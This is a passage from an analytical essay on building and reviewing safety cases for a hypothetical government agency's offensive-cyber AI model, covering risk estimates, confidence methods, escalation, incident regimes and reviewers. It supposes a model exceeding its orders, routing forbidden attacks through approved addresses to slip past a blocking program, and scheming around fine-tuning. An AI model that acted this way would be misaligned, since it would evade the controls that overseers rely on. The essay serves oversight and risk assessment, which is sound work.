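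The assumed cost matters as much. If a stolen model did £3 billion of harm instead of £1 billion, total expected harm would be £12 million, with £6 million from theft and £6 million from the other three hazards combined. The total risk could also rise to 1.6% if the model worked so well that the agency ran 3,000 operations instead of 1,000, because the risks from spreading code and from the model exceeding its orders might both triple.

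The estimate for the model exceeding its orders is the hardest to support with tests. Over 1,000 operations, a yearly risk of 0.2% allows each operation only a two-in-a-million chance of a serious event. Confirming that directly would take about 1.5 million test runs without a failure. The authors can break the number down instead:

1. In 100 tests with orders that forbid an attack, the model never attacks, so its failure rate is probably below 3%. Over 1,000 operations, that allows up to 30 forbidden attacks.
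2. The blocking program misses one forbidden attack in 1,000, which leaves a 3% chance that one gets out during the year.
3. One in 15 of the attacks that get out causes a serious event, which gives 0.2%.

This calculation does multiply probabilities, so it is valid only if the model and the blocking program fail independently. A model strongly disposed to finish its task might route an attack through an approved address. If that made the program miss one attack in 100, the risk from this hazard alone would be 2%.

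A fairer summary of the whole calculation might be "about 0.8%, plausibly anywhere from 0.3% to 3%". That range doesn't support a flat claim that the risk is below 1%. The agency could add precautions until even the top of the range is below 1%, or ask a minister to accept the uncertainty in writing. It would be much easier to lower an estimate from 0.4% to 0.2% because the total came out too high, so a reviewer should look for signs of this in earlier drafts.

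### How much confidence the argument deserves

The argument itself may also be wrong. A forecaster who says there is a 0.8% chance of a flood may be using a bad model of the river, so a careful reader would want to know how often that forecaster's methods fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a probability that is part of a claim from one that measures confidence in the argument for that claim.

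They use a method called Assurance 2.0, which starts by checking that each step follows logically and then searches for defeaters. These come in three types, which the sub-claim about theft can illustrate:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, a piece of the model turns up on a foreign server.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the people who tested the site's security also designed it.
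- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks the link to the claim. The tests may show that nobody can copy the model over the network, which says nothing about an employee who walks out with the disks.

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level one. This strict rule stops authors from using good test results to hide a serious doubt.

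To put a number on confidence, the authors can add up their doubts. If an argument needs *n* components to be true, and *P*ᵢ is the probability that component *i* is true, then:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − [(1 − *P*₁) + (1 − *P*₂) + … + (1 − *P*ₙ)]

This is the same rule that gave the 2.5% limit, applied to errors in reasoning instead of accidents. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fragment of an argument about how fast a developer could take a dangerous model offline. The fragment had only seven components, but each needed a probability of about 99.3% to give 95% confidence in the conclusion.

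The agency's argument would be longer, and with 20 components at 99% confidence each, the formula guarantees only 80% confidence in the whole argument. The 0.8% estimate applies only if the argument is right. Suppose confidence in the argument is 95%, and the yearly risk is 5% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 5%, or 1.01%, and the agency fails. With 80% confidence, the overall risk is 1.64%.

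Most practitioners distrust such numbers. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people interviewed had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view. The inventors of Assurance 2.0 also say that the absolute values mean little and that the numbers are best used to compare versions of an argument. That seems right, since the 1.01% is no more precise than the guesses behind it. But the calculation shows that an agency with a thin margin needs to increase its confidence as well as improve its precautions.

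Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the guesses more consistent by asking 50 copies of a small OpenAI model to estimate probabilities over several rounds. The estimates put seven of the eight defeaters to the 2024 cyber template at 62–73% likely to hold, and the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Repeating the exercise gave similar answers, which is useful for reproducibility but is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

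More evidence increases confidence only if it could have come out differently. Suppose the agency's testers fail to steal the model, and a reviewer now thinks there is a 70% chance that the site is secure. If the same testers repeated the same attack, they would fail 99% of the time at a secure site and 95% at an insecure one, so by Bayes' theorem another failure would raise the reviewer's estimate only to 71%. In an exercise where trusted employees try to smuggle out a disk, they might fail 95% of the time at a secure site but only 40% at an insecure one, so their failure would raise the estimate from 70% to 85%.

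### Should escalation be in the total?

The four hazards leave out retaliation by a foreign government that discovers an operation. Even a 0.3% yearly chance of a serious event from such retaliation would raise the total to 1.1%, and the agency would fail.

The best reason to leave the risk of retaliation out of the safety case is that nobody can estimate it well. The rate at which states attacked a rival's weapons programme runs from zero to 75%, depending on which historical cases count. An estimate of anywhere from 0.1% to 10% for serious retaliation would swamp everything else in the table, and a reader could no longer see that banning self-spreading code helped. Ministers and diplomats also know more about a rival's intentions than engineers do, and voters can hold ministers responsible for starting a conflict.

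On the other hand, escalation may be the worst possible outcome. A minister who reads "0.8%, below the threshold" may reasonably assume the figure includes the risk of war. Technical choices also affect escalation. A model that strays into a nuclear early-warning network is far more dangerous than one that stays in a trade ministry, and the engineers are the ones who can prevent this.

It seems better to keep escalation out of the sum but put it on the first page as a separate claim: "The minister has considered how the target's government might respond and accepts that risk." The page should include a range of probabilities, the worst plausible outcome and the minister's signature. The authors should still be responsible for the technical part, such as showing that the blocking program excludes every known address connected with nuclear command. Without the signature, the safety case is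 incomplete and the agency shouldn't start.

### After the first operation

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for lacking several ordinary tools from older industries. One is the hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what someone is doing about each item. Another is a risk owner, a named person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. They also note that engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to manage it. Banning self-spreading code comes close to removing a hazard, so it should come before approvals, which depend on an officer paying attention every time.

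The agency also needs a rule for when to reopen the case. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes one as part of a "national security case". Before releasing a powerful model to the public, a developer would have to argue that it doesn't threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. That agency could then investigate and order changes at every relevant developer. American nuclear plants already report near-misses in a similar way. In 2024 one plant notified the regulator that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

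Under the rule, the hypothetical agency would have to report problems that a count of accidents would miss. If an officer approved 200 networks in an hour, there might be no harm, but the claim that a person checks each network would be false, and the agency would have a day to report that.

Ortega designed the scheme for a government overseeing companies, though, and here the government is running the model. An agency would gain very little from reporting incidents to itself, so the reports would have to go to someone outside it. The scheme also gives authors a reason to claim as little as possible, because an incident can only weaken claims that the case makes. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that officials check before release that each case makes broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

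Feakins and colleagues object to the term "national security safety case" because safety cases and security cases have developed as separate fields, and attempts to combine them have run into practical difficulties. Their objection has some force. Thieves look for ways around safeguards, so evidence of protection against theft goes out of date much faster than evidence about a hazard such as metal fatigue. But the agency can't leave theft out merely because it belongs to another field. It would do better to give that sub-claim its own experts and an earlier review date.

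A rule about incidents also requires someone to be able to fix the model. In the United States, a June 2026 presidential memo requires companies to get approval before altering AI models that the military uses, according to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026). This helps a safety case because the agency runs the same model that testers examined, but it could also delay an urgent repair. The people writing the case should agree in advance who can approve a fix outside working hours.

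### Who can review a secret case

A reviewer needs a security clearance, enough skill to question the evidence, and a job that doesn't depend on what the review concludes. Few people have all three. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* reports that skills gaps and barriers to sharing information limit outside checks on AI in British defence.

The American system for testing new models shows how easily the roles merge. Under an executive order, the director of the NSA both helps set the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. The White House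 later declined to release key documents to a nonprofit group despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers might train models on them, but it is harder to justify keeping the public from knowing what the government is testing for.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they are independent of the developers whose models they would assess, since they take no money from them. But they are not independent of the government. Several work mainly for the Defense Department, which also runs the NSA, so a centre that rejected the NSA's safety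 case might worry about losing its next contract.

The hypothetical agency would need more than one reviewer. A research centre could check the technical evidence. A judge or inspector general could check that the approvals are real and that the excluded harm matches what the minister signed. The developer's cleared staff could examine the claims about the model without learning any target's name. Powell and Oswald similarly want reviewers with technical, ethical and legal skills, and contracts that oblige suppliers to share what they know. Their research dates from mid-2023, before models could run long hacking operations, so their template would need additions to cover the model's own behaviour.

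People without a clearance could still help. The agency could publish a version of the argument with fictional targets and rounded numbers, then pay outsiders to find flaws in it. The outsiders couldn't tell whether a test result was wrong, but they might notice that the tests don't support the claim, or that the argument omits a fifth hazard. Barrett and colleagues give an encouraging example from missile defence, where an outside review found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

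An independent reviewer can also be ineffective. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but was still "riddled with errors", according to *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, says officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. A reviewer therefore needs the power to stop the deployment and enough time to examine the evidence.

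### Signs of a bad case

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults that he found in military safety cases, and adds seven traps described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Many would look familiar in a case for an AI model, and some problems are specific to a government operator. A reviewer should be suspicious if:

- **The scope excludes the main harm.** The authors count damage from a stolen model but leave out escalation, or call every hotel guest a target, and nobody has signed for what they left out.
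- **The authors assume that the system is safe because nothing has happened yet.** The people who wrote the Nimrod case thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, in the words of the inquiry that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes. A hundred quiet operations would be an equally weak reason for confidence.
- **The threshold appeared after the estimates.** An agency that first measures a risk of 1.4% and then chooses a limit of 1.5% has learned nothing about whether the risk is acceptable.
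- **The operators don't know the case.** A reviewer can ask the officer on the night shift what to do if the blocking program fails. At the Nimrod's base, very few people could have answered a similar question.
- **Trivial hazards get as much space as catastrophic ones.** Haddon-Cave found that consultants padded documents to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor".
- **The summary is more confident than the records.** A box in a diagram says that the agency has dealt with every hazard, but the hazard log lists three open problems with the blocking program.
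- **Excuses replace repairs.** Kelly calls this the "apologetic safety case". For example, the authors admit that the model sometimes ignores its orders but say that officers usually notice.
- **An audit checks only the paperwork.** The auditor confirms that someone ticked the approval box for all 3,000 networks, without checking who owned any of them.
- **No event could count against the claims.** If the authors promise only to use the model "responsibly", nobody could ever report an incident under Ortega's rule.

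Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities later rejected the idea. A reviewer can get much of the benefit without the new name by asking the case's authors for one page arguing that the agency should not have the model. If they can't make a strong argument, they probably haven't looked hard enough for defeaters.
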